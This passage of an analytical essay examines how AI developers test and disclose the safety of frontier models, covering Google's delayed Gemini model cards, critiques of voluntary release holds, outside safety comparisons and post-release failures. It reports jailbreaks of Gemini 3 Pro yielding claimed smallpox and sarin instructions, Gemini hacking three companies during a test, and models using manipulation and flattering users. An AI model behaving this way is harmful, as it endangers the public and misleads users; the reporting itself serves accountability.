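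thezvi replied that a system which makes expensive reasoning easy to use also helps people who couldn't have built one. Neither of them thinks that a company should publish only low-budget results, so the first two questions in the check survive Brown's objection. A company can answer them in the base model's card.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had already faced a longer dispute about timing. On 25 March 2025 it gave everyone free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without publishing a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card, and listed three sets of promises that critics believed Google had broken.

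- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including their safety evaluations and limitations.
- Under a G7 code of conduct that October, it agreed to report publicly on what its advanced systems could do and where their use was appropriate.
- At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it agreed to be open about its risk assessments and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in them.

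Google replied in a statement to Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

"Experimental" is a weak excuse for a model that anyone could use, because the label doesn't stop a user from asking for help with an attack. But the charge that Google broke its promises is stronger on some points than on others. As Nolan and Kahn quote them, the White House commitments specify what a report should contain but set no deadline. The Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment covers testing, which Google said it had done, so PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that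 commitment.

The Seoul text also commits companies to explaining what role outsiders play. When Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, Google did not answer. The text allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but a yes or no seems unlikely to have done either.

The model card Google published on 16 April, 22 days after the release, did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in the technical reports that came out by June. In the update of 9 May, Google said it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family and would publish the next one when the 2.5 series was generally available. Under that policy, people could use a powerful preview for months before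 they could read Google's full account of how it was tested.

Google's later record is better but uneven. It published a model card and a separate safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in the month the model came out, and its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, a whole model rather than a mode, covers outside testing. Between the two, in February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think without applying the lesson of 2025.

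Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI, like Google, was late, publishing the card for its Deep Research product weeks after release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told them that companies unable to keep even basic promises on transparency were releasing models too quickly. Alternatively, testing may have gone well and nobody had the job of writing it up on time, which would be less alarming but would leave the public just as uninformed.

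### What critics say about voluntary holds

#### Nobody outside saw the original date

In December 2026 the blog Tech Trenches attacked Anthropic's delay to its next training run, objecting mainly that the company is the only source for both the November and January dates and alone decides when the security work is finished. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as capabilities research, which must wait 14 days before using a new model, and what counts as exempt safety work. Tech Trenches complains that there is no mention of anyone outside the company checking which jobs used the model.

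The best reply comes from the blog's own evidence. Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed a delay, and because a false statement there carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was real. But the disclosure doesn't establish what the company did with the time.

Google's hold on Gemini 3 Deep Think has a milder form of the same problem. The public could see when the hold began and ended, but not whether Google had ever planned to release the mode sooner. A company could easily fix this by giving an auditor its planned launch date before the final tests begin and publishing the date afterwards.

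#### The company chooses what to disclose

In September 2026, after a Wall Street Journal investigation, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). Anyone who judged Google's testing from public documents that summer was missing an important fact about it.

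Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. Google withheld the details of its weapons scenarios for 2.5 Deep Think because they might help an attacker. That reason justifies withholding attack details, but not whether an incident occurred or what share of jailbreaks a safeguard stopped. thezvi found that in the Gemini 3 report, Google described tests of its safeguards but didn't give the results. Google also reported that the model used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, but didn't give the rate. He concludes that the missing numbers must be bad.

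How safe that conclusion is depends on the company's habits. Suppose a test is equally likely to go well or badly, and a company publishes 90% of its good results and 30% of its bad ones. If it publishes nothing, the chance that the test went badly is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%

Suppose a result has a 50% chance of being bad. If a developer publishes only 10% of its results, regardless of what they show, an unpublished result still has a 50% chance of being bad. Google published an unflattering result for 2.5 Deep Think, which is some evidence that it doesn't always hide bad news. Observers therefore have reason to ask for the next edition's missing scores, but their absence doesn't prove there is a problem.

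Embedded evaluators could reduce this difficulty, but companies can also limit what these evaluators publish. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

#### Holding back can be good publicity

Tech Trenches lists warnings and delays that happened close in time to a product launch or a financing event. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the essay announcing the delay appeared on 30 November. The shares rose about 7% that morning. The blog adds that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and that it can't prove anyone chose the dates on purpose.

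The pattern in the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because busy companies always have a launch or financing event coming up. If a company has one every 30 days, a date picked at random has a two in three chance of falling within ten days of one. The stronger part of the argument is that Anthropic lost little from the delay in the short run, because it kept releasing the products it was selling, and a hold is more convincing when the company loses something by it.

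A hold can win good press and still give testers time they need. If the public treats every hold as marketing, companies get no credit for the real ones and have less reason to attempt them. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, hopes people will welcome companies' decisions to pause rather than treat them as obstacles to progress. He was commenting on OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a whole model rather than a mode, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published the day after the announcement.

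#### The company sets its own bar

The experts in that collection supported the decision but did not want to rely on the next one being as good. Barez called it great news and asked for independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it "one small step" and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's thought it strange that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

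A carmaker, however, has to meet standards set by others, and outsiders can test the brakes. Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez added that OpenAI would need evidence beyond the tests that revealed the fault before it could call the problem solved.

The case for letting companies decide whether to release a model is that they know the most and can act fastest. OpenAI could call off a launch within days, while a regulator would first have to get the model and learn to test it. This is a good reason to want companies to hold back models voluntarily, but it doesn't explain why only they should be able to. Barez also saw a danger in outside oversight, that companies might capture the regulation and the evaluators meant to check them.

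### What outside comparisons measure

Independent comparisons can save a reader some of this work, but they measure different things.

| Comparison | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Dangerous-capability tests that companies report | Five tests of AI research ability for OpenAI, "None" for some competitors |
| Dan Hendrycks | Jailbreaks, help with bioweapons, overconfidence, deception and harm by agents | Gemini 3 worse than the GPT, Claude and Grok models |
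| *State of Jailbreaks* | Time that specialists need to break the safeguards of recent models | About 30 minutes for some developers, about five hours for others |

The Future of Life Institute's comparison comes closest to rating pre-release testing, because it records which tests a company reports and under what conditions. It is more useful for finding gaps than for judging quality. A simple count ranks a company that runs five easy tests above one that runs two hard ones, and a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little looks worse than it is.

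Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares how the models behave. thezvi cites his results and agrees, having found that Gemini 3 Pro tends to give users the answers they seem to want. A bad score of this kind shows a weakness in the product, but the company may have found that weakness in its review and accepted it.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers safeguards only. A tenfold difference in the time needed to bypass them is large enough to matter to an attacker who has only an afternoon, but one who has a month would probably succeed either way.

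A developer could therefore do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another without either being wrong. The comparisons also assess companies or base models, so they can't replace evidence about a particular reasoning mode that has its own thinking budget.

### Failures after release

On 1 December 2025, Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* relayed a report from South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper. Aim Intelligence, a Seoul start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses, said it had broken through Gemini 3's protections in five minutes. The model then gave instructions the team called "viable" for making smallpox virus, built a website explaining how to make sarin gas, and produced a slide presentation mocking its own failure.

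The product was Gemini 3 Pro, not Deep Think, which subscribers could not use until three days later. AIM Intelligence names Gemini 3 Pro in its press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026).

The report is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards could be bypassed, but weaker evidence that the instructions would have worked. "Viable" was the testers' own word, and Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* points out that the team had not published its prompts or full results. Aim Intelligence also has a commercial interest in alarming results. The claim may still be true. Google DeepMind itself listed vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks, saying that the model had improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro in this respect but that the problem was still an open research question.

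A quick jailbreak is weak evidence that Google's review was worse than anyone else's. thezvi notes that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, broke Gemini 3 Pro right away, and that this happens every time. If specialists break nearly every new model within a day, another success says little about how careful the developer was. *State of Jailbreaks* offers a reason why a model can look robust in its model card and fail in public the same week. Companies concentrate on preventing certain kinds of misuse, and other requests remain much easier to unlock. But instructions for smallpox and sarin belong to the category that companies say they protect most carefully, so this jailbreak report deserved more attention than one about an offensive joke would have.

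It also raised the question of whether the same attack would work on Deep Think, which may have shared some of Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards. Google had three days to try it with the mode's much larger thinking budget, but the card contains nothing about such a test. Android Authority had asked Google for comment but had not received an answer by the time it published its article.

A failure counts most heavily against a review when the company relied on the safeguard that failed. Anthropic protected Claude Mythos Preview, a whole model rather than a mode, mainly by limiting access to trusted organisations. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement. That is a serious failure of the access limits, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had measured the model's abilities correctly.

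A quiet period after release is hard to interpret. It may mean that the safeguards work, that nobody skilled has tried to break them, or that someone has succeeded and kept it secret. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins four months after they happened, and it had held Gemini 3 Deep Think back for only 16 days.
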